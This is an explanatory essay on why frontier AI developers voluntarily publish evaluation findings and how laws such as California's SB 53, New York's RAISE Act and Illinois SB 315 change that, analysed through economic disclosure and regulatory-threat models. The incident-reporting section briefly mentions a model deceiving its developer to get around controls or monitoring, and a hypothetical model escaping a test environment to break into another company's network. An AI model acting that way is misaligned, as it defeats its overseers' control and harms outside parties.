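# Why AI developers disclose evaluation findings voluntarily, and whether doing so pre-empts regulation

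## What AI developers publish about evaluations and what the law requires

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, test those models for dangerous abilities. They publish part of what they find in reports that accompany new models, and they keep standing safety policies on their websites. Developers began doing this when no law required it, even though competitors, journalists, plaintiffs and legislators can use some of the findings against them. For example, a company may report that its product could help someone plan a biological attack.

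One proposed explanation for voluntary disclosure is that a company already publishing its evaluation findings can tell lawmakers that a binding rule is unnecessary, or offer its own practice as the model for a mild one. Testing this explanation requires knowing which disclosures were voluntary. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of three American states signed laws that make much of this disclosure compulsory.

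### Evaluations, system cards and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The most important here are tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or making weapons, and dangerous behaviour, such as evading human control. An evaluation finding is a result of such a test, including a failure or accident during testing.

Many evaluations concern biological weapons. Evaluators may write questions with help from biology experts and then compare the model's long answers with experts' answers, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic also ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. It tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it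 on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark.

Developers report such tests in a system card, or model card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards. An early example is OpenAI's card for two 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI tested whether the models could help people create biological threats and found that they could help experts with operational planning for known threats. It rated both models "medium" risk on this basis and released them. Some months later, after testing versions of its deep research system that lacked safeguards, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

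The move from experts to novices matters because of a second document, the safety framework, which is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given results. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets the "High" level for biology at meaningful help to novices, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Reporting that a model is "on the cusp" is therefore close to announcing that the next one may face restrictions.

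METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. That last commitment deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a test that doesn't draw out those abilities can make a model look safer than it is. The companies also choose their own thresholds. Microsoft rates a model "medium" on weapons if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, while the lower of the two weapons thresholds in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework concerns significant help to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. Cohere's framework focuses on other risks, including malware and discriminatory outputs. The same test result can therefore restrict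 a model at one company and change nothing at another, so readers need the company's framework to interpret a model's card.

### Four kinds of disclosure

System cards and frameworks are the most visible forms of disclosure, but developers also share information in ways the public may never see. It helps to distinguish four kinds of disclosure.

AI developers publish test results and policies that state what they intend to do. These policies place little burden on a developer until a test result triggers one of its commitments. Developers also privately share findings, or access to the model itself, with government bodies or outside evaluators. Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, and the developer may have less choice about their timing because a victim or an employee may disclose the incident first.

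Any of the four can be substantive, meaning specific, inclusive of unfavourable results and open to checking by an outsider. Any can also be selective, meaning that the developer publishes the favourable results and leaves out the rest. An outsider needs fairly extensive access to check a result. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR reference for laboratory staff, lists the access that evaluators should have, as appropriate to the risk, under the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. It may include the model's internal activations, a version with minimal guardrails, and earlier test results. The recommended minimum is twenty business days of access before release. A company could publish a very long system card without giving any outsider such access, so length is a poor guide to whether a disclosure is substantive.

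### Duties in force or enacted by December 2026

The EU's AI Act is binding on developers, but signing the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and, Kodama and Chen note, may face more requests for information.

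In the United States, the duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 was the first and has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its duties start in stages, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out.

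The table draws on those accounts and on three legislative texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. A "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

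| Law | Who it covers | What developers must publish or report | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver; the Code covers its signatories | Under the Code: serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; independent outside evaluation of new frontier models, with an exception for models "similarly safe or safer" | Code: August 2025. Enforcement: scheduled for August 2026 | Kodama and Chen |
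| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework (large developers) and a transparency report with each new model. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | 1 January 2026 | California Legislature; Goodwin |
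| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but with a more detailed framework and 72 hours for incidents; large developers also file a statement of ownership and contacts | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Kodama and Chen |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As in California, but with 72 hours for incidents; large developers also file a statement of ownership and contacts, undergo a yearly independent audit and publish the redacted audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |

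The transparency report is the requirement closest to existing practice. Every covered developer must state basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. All three states accept a system card that contains this information. Illinois sets no separate start date for the report, so on a plain reading the duty begins when the law takes effect in January 2027.

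Lawyers differ on how much the state laws diverge. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. On publication, the first view seems more accurate, because the lists of required contents are almost word for word the same, though Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form. The audit requirement is a real difference. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted material. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's disclosure requirements and its own framework, not on whether the model is safe.

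All three laws make a large developer's published framework legally enforceable. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The California maximum would not ruin a developer subject to the heavier duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue. Developers can also reduce their risk of a violation by committing to less in their frameworks.

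Incident reporting under the state laws covers only four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without injuring anyone, the incident could well fall outside all four. The EU Code sets a lower bar and requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity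 breaches within five days.

Information that developers report to a state may not become public. In California, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from the public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Developers may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

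### What was voluntary in 2023, and what still is

None of these laws had been enacted in September 2023, when the first companies published safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and METR records four more joining since. When the California Legislature made frameworks compulsory, it found that the major developers had "voluntarily established" publication as best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's text includes the same point in nearly the same words.

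Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty in this way is called codification. The companies' disclosures did not prevent California from passing a law. They may still have influenced how much the law required, since the legislature asked for roughly what the leading companies already did, a year after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill.

The state laws leave much disclosure optional. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not the detail a specialist would need to judge a test, though California encourages fuller disclosure. They also need not publish results unrelated to catastrophic risk. Public results are optional for a model that the company uses only internally, because the duty to publish arises when the company makes the model available to third parties for use. A company must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it appears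 to comply if it truthfully reports that none did. These provisions do not require a developer to publish anything if all its models stay below 10²⁶ operations.

A voluntary disclosure is therefore best defined as information that a developer published or shared with a government when no law required that developer to do so. This includes frameworks from early 2024 but excludes large frontier developers' frameworks from 2026, although individual passages in the later frameworks may go beyond what the law requires.

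The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

### Two meanings of "pre-empt"

People debating these laws use "pre-empt" in two senses. In ordinary speech, a company pre-empts regulation by acting voluntarily so that a binding rule is never adopted, comes later or is milder. "Forestalling regulation" is a clearer name for this. A company's incentive to do it depends on the regulatory threat, meaning how likely the company thinks a binding rule is and how much that rule would cost it.

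In American law, preemption means that a higher level of government's law overrides a lower one's, as when federal law overrides state law. SB 53 has a clause that makes it inapplicable wherever federal law preempts it, and it in turn overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject. The administration has so far tried to displace state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The article also describes a pending House bill that would limit new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

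A company might back a mild federal law because that law would override stricter state laws, and at the same time cite its own system cards as proof that a mild law is enough. Support for federal preemption is usually on the public record, in letters and testimony. It is much harder to establish whether disclosure forestalled a rule, because that depends on what lawmakers would have done without the disclosure.

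## Why a developer reveals or withholds test results

Even if no legislature were considering rules on AI, a developer would still have to decide whether to publish its test results, because customers, investors, employees and courts react to them too. Economists have studied this decision since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary products and company finances. Their simplest models predict that firms will voluntarily reveal almost everything. If that held for AI developers, nobody would need the threat of regulation to explain voluntary disclosure. But the prediction fails under several conditions, most of which apply to AI.

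### Unravelling

Economists call the prediction "unravelling". It comes from two 1981 articles, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five developers have each tested a model and know its safety score, and the scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where higher is safer. Buyers pay more for a safer model and know that these five scores exist, but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, buyers value each model at the average, 50. The developers with 75 and 100 could charge more if buyers knew their scores, so they publish. The three remaining scores average 25, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 12.5, so the developer with 25 also publishes. The developer with 0 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its score because it is the only one still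 silent.

Grossman makes the argument for a single seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, so it doesn't depend on competition. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Milgrom means the argument to cover firms reporting to their regulator as well as salesmen, so a legislator should be as suspicious of a developer's silence as a customer would be.

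Both authors assume that sellers may withhold information but don't lie, and that others can check what they say. Grossman's example is a doctor, who can name his medical school but can't prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a public biology benchmark is like the name of the medical school, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. The statement "our model is safe" is more like the claim to be the best doctor, because the developer can't prove it. Trials of how much a model helps novices are in between, because an outsider could repeat them, but only at considerable expense.

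Milgrom points out a more demanding assumption, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many results, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer allows for this and assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. Real readers may be less suspicious, a possibility that laboratory experiments have examined. A system card with hundreds of results could therefore be entirely true and still selective in what it presents to a busy reader.

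Developers also choose the tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that when sellers decide what information to generate, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A developer reports this kind of pass when it says its AI model stayed below the company's own "High" threshold. In the paper's economic model, a planner could make the market better informed by raising the standard for a pass.

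The unravelling argument holds only if everyone agrees on which results are favourable, and they may not agree about tests for dangerous capabilities. Skill in biology or in finding software flaws worries a legislator, but a drug company or a security firm might pay for it. When OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, it was giving a warning but also telling customers and investors how capable the models were. Some disclosures that look self-damaging may therefore have a commercial explanation. That explanation is much weaker for findings that safeguards failed or that a model deceived its users, which few customers would regard as a selling point.

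### When silence is believable

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the developer has a result to hide. Dye (1985) dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, where investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is concealing information or never had any. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a product test that is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish him from a seller whose test was inconclusive. This could easily happen in AI testing, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities is largely inconclusive.

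The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let scores be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and let each developer have a one-half chance of having tested. Somewhere there is a score, *t*, at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. Publishing brings a valuation of *t*. Silence brings the average score of all the silent developers, who are of two sorts. Half of all developers never tested, and their models average 50. A further share, *t*/200 of all developers, tested and scored below *t*, and their models average *t*/2. Setting the two valuations equal gives

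*t* = (½ × 50 + *t*/200 × *t*/2) ÷ (½ + *t*/200),

which simplifies to 50 − *t* = *t*²/200. The solution is about 41.4. The same answer follows from the general equation for Dye's cutoff that Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set out.

Developers with results below about 41 therefore stay silent, and buyers value their models at 41, which is more than any of them is worth. Models from developers that never tested are worth 50 on average, but buyers also value these at only 41 because they suspect the developers of hiding poor results.

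The cutoff depends heavily on how likely buyers think it is that a test took place. The table repeats the calculation for three probabilities.

| Chance that a developer has tested | Developers withhold scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

As testing becomes near-certain, the outcome approaches full unravelling. Even disclosures that contain no results therefore have some value. If a company's safety framework commits it to testing every major model, outsiders can infer that results exist, and later silence is harder to explain. A legal duty to state how far outside evaluators took part should have a similar effect. Hiring outside testers does not fully solve the problem, however, if the testers are profit-seeking businesses. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a profit-maximising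 certifier that chooses to leave some sellers untested, which recreates the conditions for the partial silence in Dye's model.

Robert Verrecchia reached a similar result in 1983 by assuming instead that outsiders know the firm is informed, but that disclosure is costly. Suppose that every developer has tested and that publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points. Developers that scored below 20 then stay silent. Buyers value the silent ones at 10, their average score, which is also what a developer with exactly 20 would have left after paying to publish. Buyers can no longer conclude from silence that a result is terrible, because a mediocre result may not be worth the expense of publishing either.

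Disclosing test results can harm an AI developer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the loss of commercially sensitive information, damage to reputation and greater exposure to lawsuits. It also warns that malicious actors could use the information, which is a serious concern when the finding is that a model can help with a pathogen. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) adds that writing a paper takes work. That point is about safety research in general, but it also applies to system cards.

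Another obstacle Kolt and colleagues list is that a developer may not want to report unless its rivals do. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties trying to inform the same audience. It finds that, under some conditions, one party's openness encourages the others to disclose when concealment is burdensome, and discourages them when disclosure is burdensome. If the main obstacle for AI developers is the burden of publishing, one company's detailed report on biological risk might leave its competitors content to rely on that report rather than publish their own.

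### Whether to test at all

A developer that fears a bad result can also choose not to run the test. A duty to publish results may give developers more reason not to test.

Suppose again that there is a one-half chance that a developer tests its model, and that its income rises in proportion to the score buyers attribute to the model. A developer that tests will publish any score above 41.4 and otherwise let buyers assume it may not have tested, so buyers attribute a score of 58.6 to its model on average. They attribute 41.4 to the model of a developer that doesn't test. Testing therefore raises the attributed score by about 17 points on average, because developers can withhold low results.

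If the law requires developers to publish any results they have, and the state can detect concealment, buyers can infer that a silent developer has not tested. They therefore value its model at 50. A developer that tests can also expect 50 on average, since good and bad results cancel out. Testing no longer has commercial value, so even a small cost is enough to deter it.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that when testing is free, "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that every seller has run the test and that one who publishes nothing got a bad result, so sellers test and publish. If sellers must disclose any results they have, a seller who publishes nothing can credibly claim not to have tested.

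*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) extended the analysis to tests that cost money and firms that set their own prices. In its model, firms that must disclose their results still gain something from testing, because knowing a product's risk helps them choose a better price. But they test less than they would if they could hide the results. Either system can be better for society, depending on the model's parameters. Mandatory disclosure exposes bad results that firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests and so brings more good results to light.

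Four conditions limit how far this carries over to AI:

- The firm must be free not to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, a duty to disclose would be clearly desirable. The EU's Code of Practice goes some way towards this with its outside evaluations. The American state laws, which mainly enforce a developer's own framework, go less far.
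- The result applies when firms face no liability for harm, or are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take proper care. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for harm however careful it was, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because buyers know they will receive compensation and stop caring about the risk. That reasoning doesn't work well for an AI catastrophe, whose victims would mostly not be customers and whose damage could exceed everything the developer owns.
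- The firm must want the test mainly for what it tells buyers. A developer also tests to find faults it can fix and to decide which safeguards a model needs. The larger those benefits, the less a disclosure duty will discourage testing.
- The lost tests must have been worth running. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In the example above, a test worth 17 points to the developer may do no more than move money from one company to another. A test for dangerous capabilities has social value if the developer or someone else acts on the result.

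Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, so the warning comes from people with some knowledge of how developers think, but it is a judgement and they offer no measurements to support it. They propose legal "safe harbours" that would protect a company from liability arising from what it reports.

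The effect on rigour seems more worrying than the effect on the number of tests. A frontier developer that ran no biology tests in 2026 would attract attention, but one that ran the usual tests with less time and less skilled testers might not. It would also have fewer alarming results to publish.

### Customers, investors and staff

In the models described so far, buyers are a single group that wants safety and will pay for it. AI developers answer to several groups, and there is little evidence about what each one wants.

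Business customers have the clearest reason to ask for test results, since they suffer when a model acting on their behalf causes harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers customers unqualified legal advice. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms bear the costs of accidents and bargain with the provider over fees, so the provider can recover part of its safety spending by charging more. Tsoy finds that the provider may still spend less than would be best for industry profits or for overall market welfare, because the fees don't capture the full benefit. A minimum safety standard raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider from the market.

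Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only frequent, lower-impact errors of the sort that more training data can reduce. In the main version, the provider suffers no direct loss of reputation and no liability, although an extension that adds liability gives similar results. Customers in the model respond to the provider's actual spending on safety, as if they could see it, so disclosure would make no difference. If real customers can't observe safety, a provider has even less reason to pay for it, unless it can publish something they believe.

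Demand from business customers can explain why developers publish results on reliability and resistance to misuse, but it explains less well why they publish results on pathogens. A travel agency, for example, would like to know how often the model gives bad advice, but has little use for evidence about biological weapons.

*Not Only What But also When*, a model of disclosure timing, predicts that managers are more likely to disclose early if they care about the short-term share price, for instance before issuing debt or equity. Frontier AI developers raise very large sums, so the prediction ought to apply to them, but it is less clear that disclosure lowers their cost of capital. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, the firms whose managers can forecast least precisely disclose most intensively and still face the highest cost of capital, because disclosure only partly compensates investors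 for the uncertainty. If that pattern holds for AI, a comparison between open and secretive companies could make disclosure appear to raise the cost of capital when the underlying cause is risk.

Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a better reputation for safety to attract the best researchers and the most customers more easily. They base this on an analysis of incentives, supported by surveys in which most respondents worried about AI risk and favoured work on safety. They did not measure whether any researcher chose an employer for this reason.

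A count of published papers gives a rough idea of how much scientific credit can explain. Between January 2022 and July 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on safe AI development. No law required them, and authors normally like to publish their work. But 31 of the papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes models more useful to customers, and only nine were about safety evaluations. None dealt with controlling models that their developers don't trust. If credit were the main motive, the topics would probably match what is commercially useful less closely, although the count omits work the companies chose not to publish.

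Delaney and colleagues set aside one further motive, the convictions of the people in charge. Reducing large-scale AI risk was an important aim of all three companies when they began, and some employees and executives may publish alarming results because they think the world should know. This motive is very hard to separate from concern for reputation, since either would lead a company to publish the same system card. Delaney and colleagues also caution that rising financial stakes may weaken these convictions.

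*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes a long tradition in economics of treating reputations and brand names as private devices that make firms keep their promises when no outsider will enforce them. This works only if someone finds out when a firm has broken a promise, and in AI that is often a journalist.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models the role of journalists. In its simulations, developers build either unsafe products or safe ones that cost more. Users can adopt a product, refuse it, pay for careful reporting on the developer, or follow free reporting that is no more accurate than chance. Over time, both developers and users copy the strategies that have done best. Safe development and widespread adoption can emerge without government, but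 they collapse if the reporting is too inaccurate or if either safety or good reporting costs too much.

In the model, a developer's incentive to be safe depends on how accurate the reporters are. If every user follows the careful reporters, who judge developers correctly 90% of the time, a safe developer wins 90% of users and an unsafe one wins 10%. Safety is then profitable as long as it costs less than 80% of the income from full adoption. If the reporters are right only 60% of the time, safety has to cost less than 20% of that income. But once nearly all developers are safe, a user does better to adopt without paying for reporting, and a developer can then cut corners unnoticed.

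This model doesn't include voluntary disclosure, but disclosure bears on two of the three quantities that matter. Published evaluations could make careful reporting easier and more accurate, though selective ones could make it less accurate if reporters repeat them. The model also assumes that the harm falls on users, who can protect themselves by refusing the product. Refusing it doesn't protect them from someone else's misuse of a powerful AI model.

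### Lawsuits and broken promises

A published finding can be used as evidence against the developer in court. Suppose a developer states in its system card that its model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks, then releases the model, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers would quote the system card to show that the developer knew about the risk. Because of this legal risk, a developer's own lawyers might well advise it to disclose less.

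Withholding a finding helps a developer only if the finding stays hidden. Courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and employees can go to the press or the government. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes how GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a case that included its withholding of evidence about the heart risks of Avandia, a diabetes drug. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies. Toyota paid $1.2 billion over its handling of unintended acceleration in its cars. These cases give a developer that has already run a test a reason to publish the result, but they also give a developer that hasn't run the test a reason not to. The law of liability and the incentive to test therefore have to be considered together.

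Marinovic and Varas modelled a firm that risks an expensive lawsuit if it hides bad news and the news comes out. The threat leads firms to reveal bad news early, but never with certainty. If every firm with bad news revealed it, investors would take silence as proof that a firm had none, and a firm that did have bad news would gain by staying silent. The threat also makes firms disclose less good news, because silence has become a mildly favourable sign and costs nothing. When the model includes a whistle-blower rewarded for exposing concealment, some concealment remains however severe the penalty.

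This model assumes that a firm can disclose bad news at no cost and that disclosure spares it the penalty. Neither assumption fits AI developers closely. Disclosing a dangerous capability doesn't protect a developer from a claim that it should not have released the AI system, and drug companies had reporting duties that AI developers mostly lacked before 2026. Until then, hiding a result was legally risky mainly if the result contradicted something the company had said.

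American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and securities law prohibits misleading investors. Grossman distinguishes such rules, which forbid a seller to lie, from rules that require a seller to speak. His argument depends on rules against lying, or some substitute such as a warranty, because buyers will draw conclusions from a seller's statements only if the seller stands to lose by lying. Laws against fraud therefore make voluntary disclosure more valuable by giving outsiders a reason to believe it.

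They also make promises riskier to publish than findings. A developer can check a system card before publishing it, but a safety framework contains promises about models that don't exist yet, which the developer must keep under competitive pressure it can't foresee. If it publishes a promise to halt development at a certain threshold and then continues, regulators and plaintiffs can cite a written standard that it failed to meet. The easiest protection is to write "we may consider" instead of "we will". A suspicious reader would treat the softer wording as bad news, just as Grossman's buyer treats "at least six apples". But a company can defend vague wording in court, and it may reasonably judge that few customers read its framework that closely.

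## How the threat of regulation changes disclosure

Customers, investors and courts give a developer reasons to publish or withhold test results whether or not a law is coming. A possible law adds another reason, because the developer's own disclosures may affect whether legislators think the law is worth passing. Economists have studied this mostly for pollution and company finances. Their central idea is that firms voluntarily do just enough to make passing a law not worth the effort.

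### Making a law not worth its cost

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that political campaigns are expensive. Consumers who want less pollution must organise and lobby before they get a law. The model has three steps:

1. Firms decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of entering politics.
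3. If they enter, consumers and firms compete to influence the law. If they stay out, the voluntary cuts stand.

Consumers will campaign for a law only if they expect to gain more from it than the campaign costs. Each voluntary cut in pollution reduces what they could still gain from a law. The firms therefore cut pollution just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile, as long as this costs them less than the law would. If campaigning is so expensive that consumers wouldn't do it anyway, the firms have no reason to cut pollution.

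Maxwell and colleagues compare this with a company that tries to keep a competitor out of its market, normally by threatening the competitor's profits, for instance with a price war. Polluting firms instead make consumers better off by voluntarily cutting pollution, and the consumers stay out of politics because they already have most of what they wanted. In this model, the voluntary outcome can be better than a law mainly because society saves the money both sides would have spent on lobbying.

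Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American data on toxic chemical releases. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a proxy. They found that growing membership led firms to reduce their toxic releases, as the theory predicts.

This is reasonable evidence that organised public concern changes what firms do, but weaker evidence that they act because they fear a law, since conservation groups can also hurt them in other ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives for voluntary pollution cuts besides deterring lobbying, including avoiding liability, deterring boycotts and facing fewer government inspections. A larger conservation movement could plausibly strengthen most of these at once. Pollution is also easier to measure than disclosure.

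### An illustrative example

The arithmetic is simple enough to work through for AI developers. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose disclosure is scored from 0 to 10 and a law would force every developer to score 10. Each point in the industry's average score is worth 2 to the public, and passing the law would cost the public 6. If developers voluntarily reach an average of *v*, the law would add a benefit of 2 × (10 − *v*). At an average of 7, that benefit is exactly 6, so the law is no longer worth passing. If passing the law costs 14 instead, an average of 3 is enough, because 2 × (10 − 3) = 14. If it costs 20 or more, the law isn't worth passing even if developers disclose nothing.

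The developers keep the whole saving, and the public ends up no better off than it would with the law. A voluntary average of 7 gives the public 14, and a law would also give it 14, which is 20 minus the cost of 6.

When laws become easier to pass, developers must disclose more to prevent them. Suppose a serious accident angers voters, and the difficulty of passing a law falls from 14 to 6. Developers that could prevent legislation with disclosure at level 3 now need to reach level 7, so this theory predicts a burst of disclosure after an accident. But if the accident makes the law certain to pass, more disclosure can't prevent it, and this motive disappears.

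Now suppose there are five developers. An average of 7 requires 35 units in total, and whether the law passes doesn't depend on which developers supply them. Assume that disclosing one unit costs a developer 1, so the law would cost each developer 10.

| Voluntary levels of the five developers | Average | Benefit of a law minus its cost of 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | No law |
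| 9, 9, 9, 8, 0 | 7 | 0 | No law |
| 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | Law |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 14 | Law |

In the second row, four developers each save 1 or 2 compared with the law, while the fifth discloses nothing and saves 10 by free-riding on the others' disclosures. The arrangement can last, because if any of the four cut back, the law would pass and cost that developer 10. But every developer would prefer to be the fifth, and if two disclose nothing, the other three can't make up the difference even by disclosing at level 10.

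The outcome in the last row can also persist, although it is worse for every developer than the outcome in the first row. A developer that moved alone from 0 to 10 would raise the average only to 2, and the law would still pass. Each developer therefore waits for the others, and all five pay 10 when they could have paid 7. A developer that wants to avoid regulation may rationally disclose nothing if it expects its competitors to do the same.

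Developers have more room to free-ride when a law is expensive to pass. If passing it costs 14, the industry needs only 15 units of disclosure to pre-empt it, so two developers could supply 7.5 each while the other three disclose nothing.

### When the law would be about disclosure

*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) applies the same reasoning to disclosure. Its model has two firms, one investor, and a regulator who acts in the investor's interest. Each firm will either succeed or fail. The investor can put money into either firm or into a safe alternative.

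A firm's disclosure policy is the probability that its report on its own prospects will be correct. A report with a probability of one half is uninformative, and one with a probability of one reveals everything. The two firms choose their policies at the same time, before they know whether they will have good or bad news. The regulator sees both policies and decides whether to impose full disclosure, which is costly to introduce and enforce. The firms change their policies if required and publish their reports, and the investor then decides where to invest.

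Without a regulator, the firms may reveal very little. The investor would fund them even with no information, so an accurate report could lose a firm money. Unravelling doesn't force them to disclose more, partly because each firm commits to how much it will disclose before it has any good news to report.

The regulator compares the investor's expected return under full disclosure with the return under the firms' voluntary policies, and acts if the difference is greater than the cost of regulation. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that firms facing this threat mostly disclose just enough to deter regulation.

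Their equations also show why one firm may do all the disclosing. Suppose, again for illustration, that each firm has a 40% chance of success and pays 3 per unit invested if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The safe alternative pays 1, and regulation costs 0.6 per unit invested. The outcomes for the investor are then:

- With no informative disclosure, the investor expects a return of 1.20.
- Under full compulsory disclosure, the expected return is 2.28, or 1.68 after paying for regulation.
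- If one firm voluntarily publishes reports that are correct 83% of the time, and the other's are no better than a coin toss, the expected return is again 1.68.

One informative firm is therefore enough to deter the regulator. The investor backs that firm if its report is good and otherwise backs the other firm, whose report is too vague to affect the decision. The informative firm attracts the money 43% of the time and the vague firm 57%. Under regulation, each would attract 32% of the money on average, so even the informative firm gains from deterring the regulator. But each firm would rather the other publish the informative report, and if neither does, the regulator steps in.

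When success is more likely than failure, however, one firm may choose to reveal everything, because accurate reporting gives it the best chance of publishing good news. The investor then receives more information than was needed to deter the regulator and pays nothing for regulation, so the threat of a law can serve the investor better than the law itself. But if regulation costs little enough (below 0.36 in the example), only full disclosure by both firms would deter it. The firms then have nothing to gain by disclosing voluntarily, and regulation follows.

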